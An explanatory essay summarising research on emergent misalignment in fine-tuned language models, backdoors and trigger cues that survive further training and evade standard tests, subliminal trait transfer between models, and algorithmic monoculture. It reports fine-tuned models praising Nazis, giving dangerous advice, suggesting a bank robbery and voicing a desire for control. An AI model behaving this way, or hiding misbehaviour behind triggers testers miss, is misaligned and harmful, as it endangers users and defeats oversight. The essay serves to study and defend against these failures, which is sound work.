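In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could unexpectedly change its behavior on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

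To measure misalignment, Betley and colleagues had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48. The lower figure is the better estimate, because Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions after seeing interesting answers to them but registered the 48 in advance.

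Two controls helped narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough. A model trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes apparently did not become misaligned either, so the flawed code itself was not enough. What the code implied about the assistant seemed to matter, because an assistant behaves badly when it secretly gives a customer unsafe code but not when it supplies an example for a security class.

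### A character that many answers share

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result and then got a similar one by training models on bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Only the models trained on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

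To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke GPT-4o's activity down into 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen after the harmful training, then added each one to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misbehaviour.

The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made such answers rarer. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed as a result.

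Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text. A feature for a malicious character makes bad advice more likely on any subject, so when the model is trained on thousands of incorrect answers about cars, strengthening that feature quickly reduces the training error. Strengthening it also changes the model's answers about money and politics. The feature corresponds to $s$ in the three-weight example.

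Ten features had strong effects, several of them related to sarcasm, and different training sets strengthened different combinations of them. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured these differences more systematically in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and tested them for eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and excessive agreement with the user. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data and checked whether the models had simply become less capable. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. A company that tests its fine-tuned model only for dangerous advice could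 therefore miss a rise in deception.

For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers. These models showed almost no shift, so neither the subject of the training data nor the wording of the tests can explain much of the effect. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, though, so some differences between individual models may be due to chance.

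### How often it happens

Training on bad examples only sometimes causes emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They repeated the training with a second random seed. Insecure code caused significantly more misalignment both times in only two models, both very large (235 and 671 billion weights).

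This apparent size threshold may apply only to insecure code. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues used several datasets and that risky financial advice had the strongest effects. In a small model, bad character may be strongly linked to harmful advice but not to insecure code.

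Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, an earlier saved version had learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task without becoming significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. Stopping early is easy and doesn't require access to the model's internals. But a difference too small to be statistically significant in 720 answers could still matter to a company that serves millions of users. The test also covers only ordinary prompts.

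### Repairs that hide the problem

A little further training can bring a model's misalignment score close to zero without fully repairing the model. When Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, its score fell to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5 per cent, so a correction can spread between subjects, as the damage did. However, some other kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to normal, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

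Rao and colleagues saw similar results at first. They trained a 14-billion-weight model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted a second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths of the answers, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, but the result is a good reason to check that repair data differ from harmful data only in being harmless.

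A more serious problem is that a repair may work only on the questions testers usually ask. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, the models seemed almost completely aligned on the standard questions. But when they were asked to answer the same questions in the form of Python text, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2 per cent.

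Cues unrelated to code can also trigger misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip instead. The researchers also revisited the control with educational requests and found that GPT-4.1 trained on that data became misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose, so training on the control data was not as harmless as it had seemed.

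Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent the damage during training. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the harmful examples and leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already makes the bad answers more likely, training on them does less to change how the model behaves without it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this one instruction substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. But Dubiński and colleagues found that using the instruction after training triggers misalignment, and that a similar-looking instruction with the opposite meaning can too.

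A related method teaches the model this separation before the harmful fine-tuning begins. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the average misalignment rate outside the training subject fell from 0.41 to 0.17. The method worked about as well as inoculation prompting on unfamiliar subjects but less well on the training subject.

These methods are still worth using because they make misbehaviour rarer even when the cue is present. But tests run afterwards should include prompts that resemble the training data, and a company that downloads a finished model often doesn't know what that data was.

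### How concentrated model families are

A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's weak points, such as the critical weights that Yu and colleagues found, but it may lose some of the parent's safeguards. Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on small amounts of harmless data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Five of its 18 direct children were fine-tuned models and the rest were compressed versions. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, so most of the family descended through two models that IBM's own records might not mention.

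The counts in the study allow a rough calculation of how concentrated descent is. It found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, and 119,795,843 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same parent. Each pair gives two models one sibling each, so the average number of siblings is

$$\frac{2\times 119{,}795{,}843}{191{,}072}\approx 1{,}254.$$

A few parents have far more children than this average, which about 150 equally popular parents would produce, and many have only one or two. A flaw in a popular parent could reach thousands of models directly.

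Most model families are broad rather than deep, though some lineages run to nearly 40 generations. The study found 40,922 grandparent-parent-child chains, so about 21 per cent of the fine-tuned models had a parent that was itself fine-tuned.

These figures are incomplete because they depend on what developers report. They also leave out adapters, compressed versions and merged models, which combine the weights of several models. They count models rather than users, so a derived model that nobody runs counts as much as one inside a popular product.

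Information about a parent model tends to get lost as developers derive new models from it. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's documentation is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30 per cent of derived models have documentation that appears to be automatically generated. A warning about the parent could easily be missing from its grandchild's page.

### Planted flaws and fine-tuning

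An attacker can train a flaw into a model before publishing its weights. One common form, called a backdoor, makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove it. In the earlier formula, training on task A changes behaviour B only to the extent that the two depend on the same weights. If B is the response to a trigger that never occurs in the new examples, training may barely change it.

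Dubiński and colleagues found evidence that bad behaviour can outlast later training. They first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained a cue related to code. This cue was an unintended by-product of the training data, but an attacker could choose one that testers are less likely to think of.

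This does not give a general rate of survival, and a single rate would not mean much because survival depends on how the attacker planted the flaw, how much further training the model gets, and how closely that training resembles the trigger. The measured rate also depends on the test. If a tester asks eight ordinary questions 100 times each and sees no misaligned answers, the true rate of misaligned answers to those questions is probably below 0.4 per cent. But the test provides almost no information about the rate when the trigger is present.

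### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from another model that is not its parent. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model could pick up a teacher model's preferences from text that never mentioned them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

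1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" much more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student started from the same model but mostly failed when they didn't. The reason is easiest to see if the teacher acquired its trait through a small change in weights, $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be a table of how much each weight affects each output on the training text. The teacher's outputs then differ from those of the original model by about $J\Delta_T$, even on lists of numbers. If the student starts from the original weights and takes one small step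 to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

$$\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. The student moves at least slightly towards that change unless the teacher's outputs on the text are identical to the original model's.

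If the student starts from different weights, its table $J$ also differs, so the result is no longer a square and the student may move in any direction. The same change in weights would also have a different effect. Two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so strengthening the tenth neuron could affect how one network handles cats and how the other handles car repairs.

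In the cat experiment, the teacher's trait came from an instruction, with no change to its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such an instruction acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Training on the numbers the teacher wrote gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers undid the student's change along that vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. Steering vectors taken from one model did little to help predict the numbers another model wrote, which fits the failure of most transfers between different models.

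### How much a shared start matters

Later experiments show that starting from the same weights makes a large difference but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers had published versions with different starting weights and training data. For each pairing, they counted how many students preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control student did.

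| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

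The gains are increases in the probability of naming the animal. Most transfers between models with different starting weights were tiny, but the largest gain in the fourth row was 61.1 points, so different starting weights do not always prevent transfer.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. A Qwen model that had been told to love cats produced a million lists of numbers, and two student models were both trained on them. The student built from the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few per cent.

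The effect can be fragile even when teacher and student are the same model. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training. Without that instruction, it named them in 12.9 per cent, not far above the original model's 8.9 per cent. The effect also depended on the rank of the adapter and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, but that model is much smaller, with 160 million weights.

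Models can pass on other traits besides a harmless love of cats. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to count letters in words, then had it answer ordinary instructions unrelated to counting. A student trained on those answers became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters, while a student trained on the original model's answers did not improve. The paper reports that backdoors can also pass between models.

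Choosing a student model from another family therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it, especially if the training data are ordinary prose. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) distinguishes subliminal learning from phantom transfer, in which the text carries a bias through its meaning. This bias can pass between families because models in other families can also learn from the text's meaning.

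Model family trees record which weights a model started from, but not necessarily which models generated its training data. A flaw could therefore pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs without the family tree showing any link between them.

### When a provider changes the model

Many companies call a model over the internet and never touch its weights, but their products can still break when the provider changes it. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warned about this kind of problem, which they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", long before companies built products on language models.

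*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* describes a model that bases its predictions on several inputs. If the values of one input start to follow a different pattern, training may change how much weight the model gives to all the others. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect. An engineer therefore can't improve one part of the model in isolation. Sculley and colleagues also warned of undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its owner knowing, so the owner can't warn those users about a change.

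As with ordinary software, even an improvement to a model can harm systems that rely on it. Suppose a model underestimates every delivery time by a day, and a shop corrects for this by adding a day. If the provider fixes the model, the shop's estimates become a day too long. Parnas's information hiding would protect the shop if the provider promised exactly what the model would return, but a promise to return a sensible answer still allows the outputs to change a lot.

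Average scores can hide this kind of breakage. Suppose the old version answers 90 per cent of a company's requests correctly and the new one 93 per cent. The new version might have fixed 3 per cent of the requests and broken none. Or it might have fixed the 10 per cent that the old version got wrong and broken another 7 per cent. If the two versions' errors are independent, the update breaks 0.9 × 0.07, or 6.3 per cent of all requests. To measure the breakage, the company has to run both versions on the same requests and count the answers that went from right to wrong.

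Some providers let customers keep calling a fixed version, which works like pinning a software package. This gives a company time to make this comparison, but only until the provider retires that version. Retirement affects every remaining customer at once, much as the loss of left-pad did, though customers who get notice can prepare. An adapter is an addition to one particular set of weights, so customers who have trained one may find that it doesn't fit the replacement model. Even if it does, its effects may be quite different.

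### Why repairs miss existing copies

When someone finds a flaw in a shared model, a provider that repairs the model behind its own service can protect every customer at once, including those who never heard about the problem. Shared functions have the same advantage.

The advantage is much smaller for downloaded weights, because the owner of each derived model has to hear about the repair, download the new weights, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. Some owners will no longer have the training data, and others will have abandoned the model while people still use it.

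At each generation of derived models, another owner has to pass on the repair. If each owner has an even chance of doing so, the repair reaches, on average, half of the children but only a quarter of the grandchildren. An owner can sometimes save work by attaching an old adapter to the repaired parent, but the adapter may interfere with the repair if both change the same behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a small amount of training was enough to reverse a model's earlier behaviour in either direction, so an old adapter might also undo a repair.

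Hugging Face's records would at least let a developer warn the owners of registered derived models. They would be more useful if they also listed the parent's exact version and any models that generated the training data. A student model that learned from a faulty teacher's outputs also needs repair, even though it never contained the teacher's weights.

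## Correlated errors when many organisations use the same model

A model that many organisations use can do harm that none of them can detect alone, even if it has no planted flaw and no bad update. Suppose a bank's old fraud detector missed 3 per cent of fraudulent payments and a new one on the market misses 2 per cent. The bank is right to switch, but if every other bank switches too, a criminal who finds a payment that gets past one bank can use it at all of them. Each bank sees only an improvement, because its records don't show which mistakes it shares with the others.

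### When the better algorithm leaves both firms worse off

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms can be worse off sharing an algorithm even if it is more accurate than any of their own. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) restates the argument. Two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Every algorithm approximates the one true ranking of the candidates, imperfectly but better than chance. Each firm can use its own private algorithm, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate public one. However accurate the private algorithms are, there is some better public one that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the two people hired would be better on average if both firms used their private algorithms.

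For example, two firms might be hiring from three candidates, each using either its own private algorithm or a public one available to both. Ann is worth 10 to either firm, Ben 2 and Cal 0. The algorithms usually rank them in that order but sometimes wrongly put Ann last. Each private algorithm makes this mistake 40 per cent of the time and the public one 20 per cent.

With private algorithms, the second firm can still find Ann if the first overlooks her and hires Ben. Both firms miss her only if both algorithms err, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time. If both firms use the public algorithm, a single error makes them both miss her, which happens 20 per cent of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's own hire.

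| | Other firm uses its private algorithm | Other firm uses the public algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its private algorithm | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| This firm uses the public algorithm | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Each firm does better with the public algorithm whichever algorithm its rival uses, so both adopt it and get 5.0 each, instead of the 5.2 each would get if neither did. The second firm to switch gains only 0.2 (from 4.8 to 5.0) but lowers its rival's payoff by 1.4 (from 6.4 to 5.0), because the rival had benefited from the two firms making different mistakes.

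With these values, and private algorithms that overlook Ann 40 per cent of the time, the trap exists only if the public algorithm overlooks her between 16 and about 23 per cent of the time. If it overlooks her less often than that, both firms gain by sharing it, and if it does so more often, a firm whose rival uses it would rather keep its own.

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 argument, now thinks it gives only limited reason for alarm. He and Hedden point out that the loss in the original model is modest and occurs only under particular conditions. They also cite a later result that when firms choose freely among shared and independent algorithms, the best possible total is at most twice what they end up with, so they could still lose half the achievable value. In the example, the firms end up with 10, while the best total is 11.2, with one firm using each algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan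 say the loss can be much smaller than half outside unusual cases.

### Counting the people whom everyone rejects

The 2021 argument measures what firms lose. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure in 2022 for the people on the other side of the decision, which they called outcome homogenisation. It compares how often every firm fails the same person with how often that would happen if the firms' failures were independent:

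$$H=\frac{\text{observed share of people whom every firm fails}}{f_1\times f_2\times\cdots\times f_k},$$

where $f_i$ is the share of people whom firm $i$ fails. If three firms each reject 20 per cent of applicants, independence predicts that all three will reject 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent. If they actually all reject 10 per cent, $H$ is 12.5.

The ratio of the observed share of applicants rejected by every firm to the share expected if firms decided independently is hard to compare between settings, because its maximum depends on the rejection rate and the number of firms. If three firms each reject 20 per cent of applicants and always agree, the ratio is 25. If they each reject 80 per cent and always agree, it is only about 1.6, even though four-fifths of applicants are rejected everywhere. With ten firms that each reject 20 per cent, perfect agreement gives a ratio of nearly two million. The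 observed share is easier to interpret and should be reported alongside the ratio.

In 2023, Connor Toups and colleagues applied this approach to sets of deployed machine-learning systems and reported homogeneous outcomes. Researchers later studied language models, and also examined what independent systems would have done.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Even unconnected firms assessing the same pool of applicants will often reject the same people, since some applicants are less qualified than others.

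| Applicants | Share of the pool | Chance that each firm rejects them | Chance that all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 80% | 51.2% |
| Strong | 80% | 5% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 10.25% |

Each firm still rejects 20 per cent overall, and each decides independently about any given applicant, yet all three reject about 10 per cent of the pool. That is 12.5 times the rate predicted by a baseline that uses only the firms' rejection rates. A baseline that also accounts for which applicants are weak predicts 10.25 per cent, which brings the ratio down to just under 1.

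Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that the same thing happens with language models. They reanalysed two collections of multiple-choice results that Elliot Kim and colleagues had used in 2025. In one, 72 models answered 14,042 questions, and in the other, 451 mostly open models answered 11,994 harder ones.

Kim and colleagues looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. For a question with four options, three of them wrong, their baseline was one in three. Using only these questions helps because a question's difficulty can explain why both models fail, but not why they choose the same wrong answer. However, some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70 per cent of mistaken answers and the other two attract 15 per cent each, two unconnected models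 that both answer wrongly will choose the same option 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5 per cent of the time.

Jo and colleagues therefore used a baseline from educational testing that gives each item its own difficulty. The chance that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

$$\hat p_{ij}=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the baseline could learn which wrong answers were tempting. Then they subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and checked whether what remained was still correlated between models. With baselines that ignored difficulty, the correlations were mostly positive. With difficulty included, they became much smaller, and some went from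 strongly positive to slightly negative.

This doesn't show that the models were independent. Suppose the "weak" group in the applicant example consists of capable people with gaps in their employment history, whom all three firms' algorithms wrongly mark down. The numbers in the table would be the same. A baseline that estimates who is weak from the firms' own rejections therefore attributes the algorithms' shared bias to the applicants.

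Jo and colleagues showed that the measured correlation between models' errors can depend on which other models are in the analysis. They trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and might be expected to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analysed only the random forests, the models' errors seemed uncorrelated, because any person all the models misjudged looked like a hard case. The correlation among the random forests appeared as the researchers added other kinds of model, some of which got those cases right. They found the same pattern when they analysed OpenAI's language models alone and then with other companies' models.

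Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement, because it can give everyone whom all three firms rejected a 100% chance of rejection by each. They advise researchers to decide on theoretical grounds which kinds of agreement a baseline may explain, try several reasonable baselines, and investigate any differences in the results. When they did this, the 451 models fell into two clusters that matched the models' developers more closely than their accuracy or subject. They conclude that this collection contains some monoculture. They could not tell whether there is monoculture among the other 72 models, because those models may be too alike for the test to work.

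The choice of baseline also depends on the purpose of the measurement. If three firms reject someone who can't do the job, their agreement isn't evidence of a fault, and a baseline should account for it. If all three reject someone who could have done the job, that applicant has been harmed by a shared error, even if the case was hard for every algorithm.

### Three models and one outcome

A similar problem affects a recent figure for forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known. Spiro calculated each forecast's error as the probability minus the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work like "a single oracle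 with noise".

The correlation is high partly because both errors contain the same outcome. When the answer is "yes", almost every forecast is too low, and when it is "no", almost every forecast is too high. Suppose two people pick a random number between 0 and 1 for each question, and half the questions resolve as "yes". The picks have a variance of 1/12 and the outcomes a variance of 1/4, so the correlation between the two people's errors is

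$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/12}=0.75.$$

Two sets of random guesses therefore have almost the same error correlation as the three models. The models may well share mistakes, but the correlation of 0.77 is not evidence that they do. A better test would compare their forecasts separately for questions that resolved as "yes" and as "no". Spiro compares this figure with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that another study reported among human forecasters, but the comparison is useful only if that study calculated errors in the same way on similar questions.

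Spiro's figures for average error are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three were confident and correct, but leaving these out hardly changed the correlation.

The study also tested whether people had picked up the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the last crowd forecast before that month with the first one after January 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but both the crowd and the models had also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for the truth, the crowd's remaining movement towards the models was 0.023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval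 from −0.027 to 0.073.

Spiro detected no transmission, but the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Metaculus forecasters are also unlikely to defer to these models, because the crowd was much more accurate than any of the models. The first few months after the launch may also have been too early to detect any transmission.

Another comparison was of the subjects that people and models tended to get wrong. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were similar across five subjects, with a correlation of 0.87, but afterwards the correlation was −0.28. With only five subjects, a change that large could easily be due to chance, and it was not significant in Spiro's own test. The earlier similarity would make sense if the models had learned people's biases from their writing. In that case, a model asked for a second opinion may repeat the person's mistake.

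### Whether sharing shuts more people out

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that correlated errors leave more people without a job, even when the correlation is strong. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and others have argued that if all firms use the same algorithm, an applicant rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the firms still have to fill their vacancies, so if the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up. With 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whatever system the firms use.

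They also show that sharing an algorithm does not necessarily worsen any particular person's chances. Suppose two firms choose one each from three candidates, and nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, one of the candidates, Cal, goes without a job in two of the six possible rankings. If they use separate algorithms, he goes without in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also a one-in-three chance.

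The same reasoning applies to groups, but the result depends on what we assume about the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, a shared one will certainly exclude a group, while separate ones might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but separate ones could through an unlucky combination of choices. Hedden and Raghavan think neither assumption is clearly more realistic. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

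In the part of her argument about résumé screening, Creel holds that people have no real chance at a job unless a human considers their application. Hedden and Raghavan think that passing a screen is of little use to someone who doesn't get the job. They also consider the worry that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year. They argue that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can exclude the same people just as persistently. For example, if one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, B is left out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again.

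They find that arguments about personal effort can favour either shared or separate algorithms. If one firm forwards its score to the next, an applicant can't improve between applications. But separate algorithms reward people who have the means to send many applications. A single algorithm may be easier to game, though an applicant facing several can also choose one to game.

Hedden and Raghavan's reply about exclusion depends on the number of places being fixed. In the example of outcome homogenisation, three firms each accept 80 per cent of applicants, which makes 2.4 offers per person, so places are hardly scarce. If the firms accept everyone above a set score, perfect agreement leaves 20 per cent of people without an offer, compared with 0.8 per cent if the firms' decisions are independent. They accept this but say it amounts to assuming that separate algorithms create more jobs, which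 is a fair objection for hiring.

Hedden and Raghavan's objection to the exclusion argument is weaker where one person's success doesn't take a place from someone else. If ten hospitals use the same model to read scans, all ten can miss the same tumour, and a correct diagnosis at one of them would take nothing from any other patient. The banks' fraud detectors are similar. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work, so their objection covers hiring, and to some extent lending and university admissions, but not every use of a shared model.

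A simulated freight market gives some support to the idea that limited capacity counteracts shared preferences. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 software agents choose among 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, given the same set of companies, agents built on OpenAI's models sent 34 to 38 of their 50 requests to one company, and agents built on Anthropic's and Google's models also chose it more often than any other. The company couldn't carry all the loads and its price rose, so demand spread to others. Showing each company's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third, while splitting the agents among the three developers' models had no clear effect. The study covers shared choices rather than shared errors, but it shows that using models from different developers does not guarantee different decisions.

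### Pooling many algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modelled a market in which many firms each score every candidate, and each score is the candidate's true value plus a random error. With separate algorithms, a candidate needs only one high score to get an offer, and as the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1. A single shared algorithm makes the same mistakes however many firms use it. The result for separate algorithms holds only if very large scoring errors are rare. If they are common, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and as the number of firms grows, candidates' chances of getting a job become equal.

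The advantage of using different algorithms depends on their errors being independent, which is unlikely when hiring algorithms are trained on overlapping data and given the same résumés. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, models how the benefit shrinks as errors become more correlated. Farms in the model share a cost when their errors add up, as when many of them use too much fertiliser at once. Assigning different algorithms to different farms reduced the modelled loss by 11 to 42 per cent, depending on the crop, if the errors shared by farms using the same algorithm were independent of the other algorithms' errors. With a correlation of 0.5 the reduction was 1 to 16 per cent, and at 0.95 there was no material gain. Belgaid assumed these correlations and the size of the shared cost, so the results illustrate the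 mechanism and don't estimate what farmers would save.

Hedden and Raghavan's main answer is that a shared algorithm can combine the separate ones. They simulated 1,000 candidates and gave each firm an independent, noisy estimate of every candidate's value. Separate algorithms chose better candidates than one equally accurate shared algorithm. But a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, because every decision used all the information. With ten firms, averaging cuts the typical error to about a third of a single firm's.

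They doubt that this is always practical, since somebody has to collect the data and maintain all the component algorithms. A pooled algorithm is still a shared component. Averaging cancels independent errors of judgement, but a bug in the averaging code would reach every firm at once.

Hedden and Raghavan think a lack of exploration may be the strongest objection to monoculture. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, people who share one record will abandon it and never discover the mistake. If they are split into groups with separate records, each group has its own chance of sticking with the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely than separate records to leave society wrong about which option is better.

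Hiring forces some exploration because only one firm can hire the top candidate. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, and separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one. A pooled algorithm again made better hires than either, and was about as good as separate ones at revealing the best candidates. Many online platforms also explore deliberately by showing some results they expect to be worse.

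### Training different models on the same data

Pooling judgements assumes that independent judgements are available. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with only one set of training data can produce several models that are individually accurate but seldom all wrong about the same case. They study models that give yes-or-no answers.

If a model trained on a fresh set of data has probability $q$ of getting a particular case wrong, then $k$ models trained on $k$ independent sets all get it wrong with probability $q^k$. With $q = 0.1$ and three models, that is 0.1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues want to approach this rate with less data.

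Training more models on the same data sometimes cannot prevent them all from rejecting the same qualified people. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group of qualified people whom a model can recognise only if it has seen an example. A random set of 1,000 past applicants contains nobody from the group with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, every model trained on the set may reject the whole group, however many models the developer trains. The developer needs about 4,600 applicants to reduce the chance of missing the group to 1 per cent, and about 9,200 to reduce it to 0.01 per cent. In general, reducing the chance of joint failure to $\gamma$ can require multiplying the data by an amount proportional to $\log(1/\gamma)$. This is a worst case, and many groups are easier to learn about.

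Other errors come from random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so retraining with a new seed can give a different answer. Cohen and colleagues show that retraining with a new seed reliably helps if the training method is replicable, meaning that with the same seed it usually gives the same answer about a case even when trained on different data. Because the data hardly affect the answer, a mistake must come mostly from the seed, and a new seed may avoid it.

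Let $\rho$ be the highest probability, for any case, that two independent sets of data give different answers with the same seed. If $q$ is below one half, then for at least a share $1-\sqrt\rho$ of possible training sets,

$$\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ models are wrong about the case})\le(2q+\sqrt\rho)^k.$$

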